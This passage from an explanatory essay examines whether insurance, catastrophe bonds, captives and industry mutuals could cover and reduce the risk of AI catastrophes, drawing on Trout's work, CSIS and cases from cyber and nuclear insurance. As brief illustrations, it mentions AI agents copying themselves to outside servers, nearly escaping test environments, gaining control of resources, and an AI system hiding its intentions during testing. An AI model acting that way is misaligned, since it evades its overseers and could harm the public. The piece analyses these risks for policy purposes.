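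A discount makes more sense if the same safeguard also prevents small accidents. Stronger security that halved the chance of all three losses would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $6.1 million a year and avert $555 million of expected harm. The insurer could fund a discount from its savings, and society would benefit without paying for it. A discount is harder to justify for a filter that stops a model from helping to design a pathogen, because the filter might prevent a pandemic but very few ordinary claims.

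The insurer might still reward the filter as a sign that the developer was careful in other ways. That would work only while careful developers were more likely than careless ones to install it. Once the discount was well known, a careless developer could install the filter and change nothing else.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could accurately price the risk posed by an individual AI company's technology. They expect premiums to depend mostly on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry. Trout concedes the problem is serious but replies that insurers can also refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do with customers that rely on passwords alone.

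Requiring a safeguard as a condition of coverage could influence a developer much more than offering a discount. A developer that needed insurance to operate might accept a $100 million safeguard to get a policy with a $91 million premium, because it would risk losing its whole business by refusing. But insurers would choose the conditions, and a safeguard against only the largest catastrophes would save them almost nothing. Any insurer that required it could lose the customer to a rival that did not.

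Trout's preferred design would reduce this pressure. The law would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, probably from a single specialist insurer. With no rivals, that insurer could impose expensive conditions without losing customers, and everyday accidents would not distract it. If the policy excluded the $0.5 billion loss in the example, the premium before loadings would be $4.4 million, all of it for the two larger losses.

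Even this insurer would save $2 million by halving the chance of the $50 billion disaster but only $0.2 million by halving the chance of the $5 trillion one. It would have a financial reason to reduce the risk of the larger disaster mainly where the same precautions also prevented the smaller one.

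## Whether insurers make the firms they insure safer

The objection to AI insurance assumes that an insurer charges for and tries to prevent only the losses it expects to pay. The claim about pricing is largely supported by policy limits, which cap what the insurer pays. The claim about prevention is weaker, because precautions against losses the insurer would cover may also prevent losses it would not.

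Trout recounts that when Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick. An insurer that would go bankrupt if the whole city burned would still profit from brick walls, because they reduced what it paid for fires in single houses. Brick also slows the spread of a fire, so the same walls protected the city against a fire too large for any insurer to cover.

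The best reply to the objection is that the precautions and premiums an insurer requires beforehand can prevent a catastrophe even if the insurer could never pay the claims. This depends on AI catastrophes having something in common with small AI accidents, as city fires do with house fires, and on the insurer having the power, knowledge and motive to insist on precautions.

### What the reply requires

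A developer that can operate without insurance can avoid an insurer's inspections by not buying a policy. Insurance can have much more power over a business that cannot operate without it, and CSIS gives oil shipping as an example. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that lack liability insurance, so when American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply.

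Large companies have a similar influence over AI developers, according to Trout, because developers can hardly sell to them without general liability and cyber policies. But he considers it all but certain that these policies exclude catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A law would probably have to make developers buy catastrophe cover. It would also have to rule out pure captives, which are insurance companies that insure only the business that owns them, because a developer insured by its own captive would in effect be inspecting itself. Google and Microsoft already have pure captives.

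The insurer must also be able to tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. Most people with the expertise to do this are employed by the developers. An insurer can, however, cheaply hire people to attack a live AI system and see what goes wrong, which nobody would do to a nuclear reactor. But the results may soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so a test in January may be a poor guide to the system customers use in December.

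Finally, the insurer needs enough money at stake on losses it can pay. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pass that mark if one insurer carried all of it, but not if ten insurers carried $30 million each.

Even then, the insurer would gain almost nothing from preventing losses above its limit, so it would reduce the risk of such losses only as a side effect of precautions it wanted for other reasons.

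### Precautions that prevent both small and large losses

The developer from the earlier examples has a policy limit of $1 billion. Each year it faces a 2% chance of a $0.5 billion loss and a 0.02% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. (This example leaves out its possible $50 billion loss.) Suppose half of the 2% comes from AI agents that damage customers' systems and half from copyright claims over text the model reproduces.

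The developer could restrict what its agents can access and require human approval before they change anything important. These limits would stop an agent from deleting a customer's database. They might also stop one from copying itself to outside servers and committing major cybercrimes, which is one of Trout's examples of an AI catastrophe. A filter that blocks long passages of copyrighted text would prevent lawsuits but would not hinder an escaping agent.

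Suppose each precaution costs $4 million a year and prevents a different half of the $0.5 billion losses. Suppose also that the access limits make the catastrophe a tenth less likely.

| | Access limits | Copyright filter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $4 million | $4 million |
| Fall in the insurer's expected payout | $5.02 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm averted | $105 million | $5 million |

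An insurer would have reason to ask for both the filter and the access limits. The access limits avert 21 times as much expected harm as the filter, but they are worth only $20,000 a year more to the insurer. If the developer had enough engineers for only one, and the filter was $50,000 cheaper, the insurer and the developer together would be better off financially if they chose the filter.

How much insurers reduce the risk of catastrophe therefore depends on how often catastrophes share a cause with the losses insurers pay for. Suppose an insurer's conditions halve the losses it pays for, and halve the chance of any catastrophe with the same causes. If those causes account for 40% of the catastrophe risk, the total risk falls by 20%, which averts $200 million of expected harm a year. If they account for only 5%, the conditions still avert $25 million a year, five times what society gains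 from halving the chance of the $0.5 billion loss. The insurer would then do a lot of good without intending to, but 97.5% of the catastrophe risk would remain.

Satisfying the insurer could also take engineers away from work on preventing catastrophes. If this made the $5 trillion catastrophe even 1% more likely than before, expected harm would rise by $10 million a year, more than the $5 million benefit from halving the chance of the smaller loss.

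Accidents with AI agents are probably the most like house fires, since poor access controls or a slow shutdown could turn a small failure into a large one. Deliberate misuse is less like them, because a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon might produce no insurance claims until someone used it that way. An AI system that hid its intentions during testing could also pass inspections designed to find ordinary mistakes. Nobody can yet directly measure how much the causes of everyday claims overlap with those of AI catastrophes, because there have been no AI catastrophes to compare.

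### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether insurers make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, contend that private insurers can do some of a safety regulator's work, sometimes better than the government. Insurers have detailed records of accidents and lose money when they misjudge a risk. They can also attract customers while requiring expensive precautions, if those precautions lower the premium by more than they cost.

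Ben-Shahar and Logue list ways insurers reduce risk besides pricing, such as coaching customers, writing safety codes, paying for research and lobbying governments. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and according to CSIS, state and local governments now adopt most of its model codes as law. Car insurers paid for crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags. These methods matter for catastrophes because a safety code can protect people with no connection to the insurer, and it stays in force if the insurer goes bankrupt.

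Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who criticized this view a decade later, argue that insurers mostly reduce the extra risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose a group of uninsured companies has 10 accidents a year. Once insured, they become careless and have 14, and then the insurer's inspections bring the number down to 12. The inspections prevent two accidents, but the companies still have two more than they did without insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue mainly compare insurers with government regulators, so they could be right that insurers are better inspectors even where Abraham and Schwarcz are right that insurance makes companies less safe.

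Competition can discourage insurers from making their customers safer. If an insurer pays to teach a customer to avoid accidents, a rival that didn't pay for the training can offer that customer a lower premium. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) argue that insurers as a group also want risk to persist, because nobody buys insurance against a danger that has disappeared. They accept that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer. Insurers' campaign for airbags is evidence against a strong version of this claim. Compulsory cover would weaken insurers' motive for wanting risk to persist, since customers would have to keep buying policies after they became safer.

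Trout's 2025 review of the research includes evidence for both sides:

| Type of insurance | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Car insurance with optional monitoring | Safer drivers tended to sign up, and then became 30% safer still |
| Car insurance in general | A study of traffic deaths found strong evidence of moral hazard |
| Liability cover for company directors | Insurers often failed to take steps that could limit wrongdoing |
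| Liability cover for employers | Insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits |
| Cover for frequent, minor pollution | Insurance sometimes increased harm, and at best reduced it slightly |
| Cover for major spills and leaks | Insurance appeared to reduce harm |

The contrast between minor and major pollution fits Trout's view that insurers work harder when a single loss could hurt them badly. This is the most encouraging evidence here for AI, but insurers can usually pay for an oil spill or a leaking storage tank. The finding therefore applies more to AI accidents costing a few billion dollars than to those costing trillions.

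Long-run trends are harder to interpret. American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable for injuries and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Trout counts this as a success for insurance. But technology also improved in those years, and the trend alone doesn't show how much of the decline was due to insurance.

### What cyber insurers did

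Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and its record supports skeptics more than optimists about whether insurers make firms safer. For years insurers relied on lengthy annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. Schwarcz and Wolff argue from this record that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover "in ways that encourage firms to reduce those risks" (quoted by Trout). They expect premiums to depend mainly on a firm's size and industry, so a hospital that improved its security would pay about the same as a similar hospital that did not.

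CSIS reaches much the same conclusion about cyber insurance. The market took about 20 years to mature, and in that time insurers never developed a way to check customers' security that would have let them reduce risk instead of only pricing it.

Cyber insurers made money even in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, when their claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced major attacks fairly well. The figure somewhat overstates their success, because Merck's huge NotPetya claim fell on property policies rather than cyber policies. A low ratio of claims to premiums also doesn't show that customers became safer, because the ratio would stay the same if attacks and premiums both doubled.

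Claims then jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums quickly. Trout attributes the jump mostly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which cyber insurers had not thought to price in.

More recently, cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on questionnaires. They have also broadly agreed to require certain safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for more than a password. Trout sees this as proof that insurers can find precautions that stay useful as technology changes. These practices show that insurers can agree on a few basic safeguards and check for them, but not how many attacks those safeguards prevented.

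Some cyber insurers have reduced their losses in a way that probably made customers less safe. After a breach, they supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of the failure could be used as evidence of negligence. The insurer might then pay less, but the customer would not learn what to fix.

The same practice at an AI developer could make a catastrophe more likely. If an agent nearly escaped from a test environment, a lawyer trying to limit ordinary claims might advise the company not to write a full account of how it happened, even though that account might be the best available help in preventing a worse escape.

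Trout concludes that only changes in the law can really solve this problem. Once laws made companies disclose data breaches, cyber insurers had less to hide, and he says they then put more effort into preventing harm. He welcomes California's law requiring major AI developers to report their safeguards to the government. Trout and colleagues add that insurers could demand a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

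### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

In his 2025 paper, Trout tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries and increases it in others. He first asks why companies took too little care before they were insured, because the reason determines how much an insurer could improve matters. He then asks whether insurers would make the effort.

Trout expects insurance to have the most room to reduce harm in catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the AI system. A developer already has a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because customers can abandon it, but outsiders have no such influence. Companies also tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced.

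He finds several reasons why developers of the most capable models might take too little care with such catastrophes:

| Why a developer might take too little care | What an insurer could do | How much this matters for leading developers, according to Trout |
|---|---|---|
| It could not pay all the damages | Charge for part of the harm in advance | Little for the giants; more for start-ups |
| It is racing its rivals | Hold every policyholder to the same minimum | A lot |
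| Rivals benefit from safety research they did not pay for | Fund research for all its policyholders | A lot |
| One company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | Police careless companies on behalf of the rest | A lot |
| Its founders are overconfident | Bring in people used to planning for rare losses | A lot |
| It expects the government to rescue it | Make private money pay first | Unclear |

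The race especially affects companies that are short of money. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company may take more care than is efficient if it mainly fears being bankrupted by an accident, but cuts back on care if it mainly fears failing because its profits are too low. In 2025, Trout put many AI start-ups in the second group. Anthropic now has so much cash that the description fits it less well, but it may still fit smaller developers.

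On the second step, Trout finds that insurers make the most effort when they have a few large customers, face losses that could threaten their own survival, and specialize in one industry. Little competition also helps, because rivals cannot take advantage of their work. Insurers struggle with harms that emerge decades later, as asbestos injuries did, with technology that changes quickly, and with criminals. Insurance may even attract criminals, since a kidnapper can demand more from a victim whose policy pays ransoms.

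Frontier AI has some features that help insurers reduce harm and others that hinder them. A handful of developers could cause ruinous losses, which should hold insurers' attention, but the technology changes fast and criminals may misuse it. Trout concludes that insurers could reduce harm considerably but will not do so unless governments intervene.

Trout also thinks a law would achieve little if it required many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, including everyday accidents. Insurers would mostly wait to learn about the risks from claims. The largest developers would use captives, and insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. He therefore prefers that one specialist insurer cover a few developers for catastrophes alone. The developers might own that insurer together, as nuclear plant operators own theirs.

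A single insurer could still have a reason to hold safety back. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with the best practice in its industry. If the insurer funded research that produced a better way to contain AI agents, any policyholder that was slow to adopt it would become easier to sue, and the insurer would have to pay. The insurer might therefore prefer to bring the most careless developers up to the existing standard without raising it. Trout proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless.

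Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If he is right, a premium of $91 million would hardly influence them either. The insurer's real power would be to refuse cover and so stop a developer from operating, but a government that regarded the developer as vital to national security might not allow a private company to do that.

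### What AI insurers check now

A few insurers already examine the AI systems they cover. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI and make the answers a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers a safety standard for AI agents alongside insurance.

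Trout and colleagues want insurers to do much more of this. In their plan, insurers would consider whether an independent auditor had checked a customer against a recognized standard. While the policy was in force, they would repeat the tests that helped set the premium. Eventually, they would work with the developers of the underlying models to monitor how customers used those models. Most of these measures are still only recommendations.

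The plan's main historical precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Its standards helped make testing a normal part of selling electrical goods. But a lamp usually stays the same after it passes a safety test, whereas a developer can change the model behind an AI agent overnight. A certificate for an AI agent is therefore much less useful unless someone keeps checking the agent.

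Insurers may currently be too easily satisfied with how their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey of the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed it adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The real gap could be smaller, because a business can manage AI adequately without a mature system and the two surveys may have covered different kinds of company.

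Most of these checks also concern the businesses that use AI, but a catastrophe may depend more on the developer. An audit of a hospital's AI agent could find that it has access to too many patient records, but would be unlikely to reveal whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

CSIS says that in most of the market, insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal," meaning that they exclude it instead of setting conditions for covering it. An exclusion can make a business more careful if the business can afford to pay for its own accidents, because it then bears the whole loss. But the exclusion also gives insurers no reason to inspect how the business uses AI, and people harmed by a business that cannot pay may get nothing.

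Trout wrote in 2025 that it was "too early to tell" how the new AI policies would affect the care companies take. There still appears to be no published study showing that insurance reduces AI incidents at the companies that buy it. A lower incident rate among insured companies would not by itself show that insurance made them safer, because insurers might have accepted only careful customers.

The research on monitored drivers separated these explanations and found both that safer drivers signed up and that they improved afterward. A similar study of AI would follow the same companies before and after an insurer imposed its conditions. Within a few years, it could show whether everyday incidents had become rarer, but the $5 trillion catastrophe in the example would be far too rare for the study to show whether it had become less likely.

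## Cover from investors or from the developers themselves

An insurer can pay for a catastrophe only with the money it has left afterward. Developers could instead get cover from investors who put up the money in advance, or they could pool their own money.

### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond is a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if a defined disaster happens. Polacek (2018), in *Catastrophe bonds*, follows one from start to finish:

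1. In November 2010, the insurer American Family Mutual wanted protection against tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. A separate company, Mariah Re, sold $100 million of three-year bonds on its behalf.
2. Mariah Re put the investors' $100 million in a fund that held US Treasury debt. This money was the collateral.
3. American Family, the sponsor, paid a coupon of 6.25%, or $6.25 million a year. Investors received this along with the fund's earnings.
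4. If storms cost the insurance industry more than $825 million, Mariah Re would pay American Family a dollar for each dollar above that, up to $100 million. Investors would get back whatever remained after three years.

Tornadoes killed 498 people in April and May 2011. By the end of October, the modeling firm AIR Worldwide put the insurance industry's losses at $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. Four weeks later, it reclassified one Kansas storm as having hit a metropolitan area, which raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and the investors lost their entire investment.

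American Family faced little wrong-way risk because the investors had already paid. But catastrophe bonds need far more money than insurance to back the same promises. In the pool of 1,000 businesses described at the start, an insurer could back $1 billion of promises with $19 million, while bonds would need the full $1 billion.

In *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer*, Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2012) ask why anyone would give up that saving. They find that catastrophe bonds are most useful to the buyers who would suffer most if an insurer defaulted. If an insurer defaulted after an AI catastrophe, the victims would suffer most, but the developer would have chosen the cover.

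### When the collateral or the trigger fails

Cash paid in advance protects the sponsor only if it keeps its value. Before 2008, some bond issuers relied on a bank to make up any fall in the value of the collateral. Lehman Brothers had that role for Willow Re, Newton Re, Ajax Re and Carillon, whose bonds totaled about $585 million, according to Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch*. Deals backed by Lehman made up around 4% of the market, whose size Insurance Insider ILS's *Lehman loss contribution to drop post HIM* gives as $13.5 billion.

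Insurance Journal reported in October 2008 that, after Lehman collapsed, AM Best thought Willow Re and Newton Re were unlikely to find a replacement for it. Ajax Re failed to repay its investors in May 2009. Carillon's collateral was worth too little to repay its investors in full, Artemis reported, and Newton Re defaulted in January 2011.

Investors bore these losses because no insured disaster had triggered the bonds. If one had, the collateral could have been too small to pay the sponsors in full. Sales of new catastrophe bonds stopped until early 2009, and issuers then switched the collateral to funds holding US Treasury debt. An AI bond would need the same kind of collateral, since investments in technology companies could lose value in the disaster the bond covered.

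The World Bank's pandemic bonds failed because of their trigger. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to help the poorest countries fight outbreaks, and bought another $105 million of cover from reinsurers. Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, reports that the riskier bonds paid investors 11.5% above a benchmark interest rate.

An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because their terms required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries. A separate donor fund, which a committee could release at its discretion, did pay.

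For COVID-19, the terms required a wait of at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, 250 deaths in eligible countries and exponential growth in cases there, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). AIR Worldwide confirmed on April 16, 2020, that the outbreak had met every condition. By then, more than five weeks had passed since the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and the virus had killed almost 150,000 people. The bank then divided $195.84 million among 64 countries and finished sending it in September.

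The bonds can be partly defended. The poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the trigger was met, so the money reached them earlier in their own outbreaks than the global death toll suggests, although many cases may have gone unreported. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the countries they were helping received nearly twice that. But the economist Lawrence Summers estimated that the virus might cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and the payout was about 0.001% of that.

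Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argues that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. Investors would have wanted a higher coupon for a bond that paid sooner and more often. Issuers of an AI bond would face the same trade-off.

Some triggers do work quickly. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* cites the success of earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru. A Caribbean insurance fund that has used catastrophe bonds paid Haiti about $20 million within 14 days of Hurricane Matthew in 2016. These arrangements use parametric triggers, which depend on a physical measurement such as wind speed. Polacek says bonds with parametric or industry-loss triggers pay after about three months on average, compared with two to three years for bonds whose payout depends on the sponsor's own losses.

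### A bond for AI catastrophes

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil is the law professor whose work on liability came up earlier. They set the price as follows:

yearly coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

Reti and Weil assume investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a risk multiple of 4 to 6, because the risk is new and hard to model. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They call this a floor, and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

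Five developers sharing $500 million of cover would have $100 million each, a third of OpenAI's reported insurance limit. A $50 billion bond would be large enough to matter in a catastrophe, but it would cost $5 billion to $7 billion a year at these rates and be three quarters the size of the catastrophe bond market.

*Insuring the Uninsurable* (2022), which makes the case for pandemic bonds, argues that capital markets can absorb far more risk than insurers can. Investors do have far more money than insurers, but they would still have to be willing to risk it on AI.

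The trigger would be hard to write. Reti and Weil consider three kinds:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | Ties the payout to legal responsibility | Victims could wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Pays quickly | The event might not match the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | A careless developer shares the cost with careful ones |

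They suggest combining a measurable event with a court decision, so that the event moves the money into escrow and the court later releases it. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court. With an industry-wide trigger, someone would also have to decide which losses AI had caused. If a person used a model to help make a biological weapon, for example, the investors and the sponsor might disagree about whether the deaths counted.

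One reader objected that in the catastrophes that worry people most, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry." This is a good objection for extinction, when collateral would be useless anyway, but a much weaker one for a $50 billion cyberattack.

The contract would also have to specify who receives the collateral. If it went to a developer that then went bankrupt, the victims might have to share it with the developer's computing suppliers. Paying it into a trust for victims would avoid this.

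Reti and Weil care at least as much about prevention as about compensation. They would add a surcharge to each coupon, based on a Catastrophic Risk Index that scored developers using independent tests and audits. Investors would lose no more in a $5 trillion catastrophe than in a $50 billion one, but the index could give the larger one extra weight, which is hard to do with an ordinary premium.

Competition among investors would undo part of the effect. If investors expected a developer to pay a surcharge for a danger that barely changed their own losses, they would accept a lower base coupon in return. After the sale, the base coupon would be fixed, so a better score would still save the developer money. But a surcharge of two percentage points on $100 million of bonds is $2 million a year, which is trivial for a company with $200 billion.

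Cyber insurance is the nearest existing test of investors' willingness to cover this kind of risk. The insurer Beazley sold the first cyber catastrophe bond, for $45 million, in early 2023. According to Trout and colleagues, such bonds now provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover because full collateral is expensive.

Cyber bonds show that some investors will take on a digital risk with a short history. But the sponsors of these bonds are typically insurers, which spread the risk over many customers and have little control over whether a major attack happens. A developer sponsoring an AI bond would know more than investors about its next model, and its choices could trigger a payout. Both would give investors reason to charge more.

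### Why losses in a crash cost more

Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes seldom coincide with a fall in the stock market. Even so, Dieckmann (2011) found in *A Consumption-Based Evaluation of the Cat Bond Market* that the bonds' returns correlate significantly with consumption. The link with the economy would probably be much stronger for AI catastrophe bonds, because a disaster large enough to trigger them could also crash AI shares.

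Investors should charge extra for a bond that is likely to fail in a crash. Suppose a crash leaves them so much poorer that losing $1 hurts as much as losing $3 in an ordinary year, and two $100 bonds each have a 2% chance a year of losing everything. Investors need about $2 a year to make up for the risk on a bond whose failure is unrelated to the crash, but about $6 on one that fails only in a crash. Both bonds have the same expected loss, so a credit rating would not distinguish them.

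Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, examined whether investors had charged extra, using securities built from a pool of companies' debts. The safest slice of these securities lost money only after the others were gone. That slice would fail only in a severe slump, so it should have paid much more than an ordinary corporate bond with the same rating. Between 2004 and 2007 it paid about the same. Coval and colleagues estimate that investors could have earned four to five times the extra yield by taking a comparable risk through stock index options.

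*Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, by Sang Byung Seo and Jessica Wachter, disputes that the prices were wrong. Their model, in which the chance of an economic disaster varies over time, can explain the prices of both the securities and the options. Both sides accept that insuring against losses in a crash should cost more, but they disagree about whether investors were careless before 2008.

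In the simple example, this effect alone would raise the coupon on Reti and Weil's bond from 2% to 6%, before investors charged anything for their uncertainty. Reti and Weil acknowledge the problem and suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. But whoever took the other side of that bet would lose money in the crash and want payment for the risk. The pandemic bonds also lost money while other investments were falling, so they give some idea of how investors would react. Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm had bought some, told Bloomberg that the firm would probably have invested in a new series that excluded COVID-19.

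### What unsold bonds would tell us

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale of the bonds would be useful, because if nobody bought them at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk of catastrophe was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

A refusal by investors would be weak evidence, because they could have many other reasons for it. Suppose they demanded a 20% coupon. That implies an expected loss of 4% a year if the risk multiple is 4, but only 2%, the figure Reti and Weil assume, if the multiple is 9. The coupon alone cannot show whether investors thought a catastrophe likely, disliked losing money in a crash or didn't trust the trigger.

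For example, a regulator might think it equally likely that the expected loss is 2% or 6%. The product is so unfamiliar that it has a 60% chance of not selling even if the expected loss is 2%, and a 90% chance if it is 6%. If the sale fails, the regulator should raise the probability of the 6% figure from 50% to only 60%.

A successful sale could also mislead. Buyers might have overlooked the danger, as Coval and colleagues think investors did before 2008. The price would also leave out the risk of extinction, which investors could ignore for the same reason Caplan could in his bet.

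Comparing developers would be more informative. If two of them sold bonds with the same trigger on the same day, most of the investors' general worries would affect both coupons equally. If one developer had to pay 18% and the other 12%, investors probably thought the first was more likely to cause a disaster. But they could judge this only if they knew something about each company's safety. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more than the market, so bonds cannot replace audits and testing.

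### Captives

A developer that finds outside cover too expensive can insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Suppose a developer with $200 billion puts $20 billion into a captive. The developer and captive together still have $200 billion. If the captive pays a claim, the developer is poorer by the same amount. A higher premium costs the group nothing because the money stays inside it.

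A captive can still help victims by keeping money away from other creditors. In the earlier bankruptcy example, victims collected about $37 billion of the $100 billion they were owed. If a captive had reserved $20 billion for them, they would have received that plus about $28 billion from the developer's other assets, or $48 billion in total. The computing suppliers would have received $11 billion less.

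A captive can also buy reinsurance, which brings in outside money. Without reinsurance, a captive gives the developer little new reason to be careful. Trout adds that captives need a good credit rating less than other insurers do, because they don't sell to the public. A parent that wanted its captive to take on more risk than the market would accept could probably make it do so.

### Mutuals and the nuclear example

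A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If developers formed one, each would help pay for the others' accidents. That would add money from outside the company that caused the accident, but not from outside the industry.

Trout finds that mutuals have the best record of reducing losses. Members know one another's business, can put pressure on careless colleagues, and keep the savings when accidents become rarer. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form one and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a much higher price, if they don't.

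His main model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures nearly all American nuclear plants against damage to the plants themselves. NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay for two losses at the policy limit. The power company Constellation has $1.5 billion of cover for each of its sites, so two losses at that limit would cost $3 billion. Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* puts NEIL's capital at $4 billion.

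If that runs out, NEIL can demand more from its members, up to ten times their annual premium, according to AM Best. *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of Constellation's 2025 accounts, reports that the company's share could reach about $297 million a year. NEIL has never made such a demand since 1973. In good years it returns money to its members, and Constellation expected to receive $114 million for 2025.

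NEIL also employs engineers who help members prevent losses. A separate industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sends experts from other power companies to review each American reactor about every two years. Chief executives receive the criticism in person, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes, and INPO can impose sanctions. Power companies accepted this oversight because they recognized that one company's actions affect them all, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

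AI developers have a similar shared interest but would find it harder to inspect one another. Nuclear plants in different regions often don't compete for customers, while AI developers compete everywhere and would not want a rival's engineers to see their next model. A mutual with its own inspectors could keep members' secrets, provided no single member controlled it. There are also far fewer leading developers than nuclear plants, so each would bear a larger share of any loss.

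NEIL's $1.5 billion policies pay for damage to the member's own plant and for cleanup, so their cost has a fairly clear upper limit. A developers' mutual would mainly have to compensate the public, whose losses in an AI catastrophe could be thousands of times larger.

### Whether the surviving developers could pay

Suppose five developers each put $2 billion into a mutual and promise up to $20 billion more if one of them causes a catastrophe. The developer responsible goes bankrupt and pays nothing further. What victims could collect from the mutual would depend on the other four:

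| Survivors able to pay in full | Money already in the mutual | Collected afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $10 billion | $80 billion | $90 billion |
| Two | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| None | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |

If customers blamed one careless company for the accident, they could move to its rivals, whose revenue would rise just as the mutual asked them for money. But customers might instead abandon AI, or governments might shut down every model similar to the one that failed. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's other nuclear plants also went out of service, and by May 2012 none of its reactors was running.

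A developer's fixed costs would make such a shutdown especially dangerous. Suppose a survivor has $50 billion in cash, $40 billion in annual revenue and $35 billion in annual costs, mostly for computing power it has agreed to buy. If the accident halves its revenue, it loses $15 billion a year. It could pay the mutual $20 billion at once and still cover two years of losses. If it paid $4 billion a year for five years instead, it would run out of money in the third year with at least two payments still to make.

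In normal times, a developer could raise the money by selling shares, as Anthropic did in November. After a catastrophe, the share price might have collapsed, and investors would know their money was going to another company's victims. The mutual would then face wrong-way risk, much like an insurer that had invested heavily in AI.

NEIL guards against non-payment by requiring members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide security, such as a bank guarantee. A rating would be poor protection for an AI mutual, because it reflects a developer's finances before the accident. Cash held in Treasury debt would be safer but expensive. If capital costs 8% a year, setting aside $20 billion would cost each developer $1.6 billion a year, less whatever the Treasury debt earned.

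Promises of later payment could still improve safety if developers expected to have to keep them. If five developers each had a 0.02% yearly chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, and all five halved that chance, each would expect to save $8 million a year in payments for the other four's accidents. The combined saving of $40 million is 80 times what the five would save on separate insurance policies with $1 billion limits, but only 1.6% of the $2.5 billion of expected harm they would avert each year.

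Larger promises would narrow that gap only if the developers could keep them. Even if each of the five developers had $200 billion and paid out all of it, they would raise $1 trillion, a fifth of the victims' losses.

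## The US terrorism backstop and what it does to prices

A government can tax and borrow after a disaster, so it can offer a backstop, which is a promise to pay for losses that would ruin insurers and developers. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002, and CSIS suggests a similar one for catastrophic AI losses. The program revived terrorism insurance, which had almost vanished. But insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal cover, so their prices reflect only part of the losses they insure.

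### How terrorism cover vanished and came back

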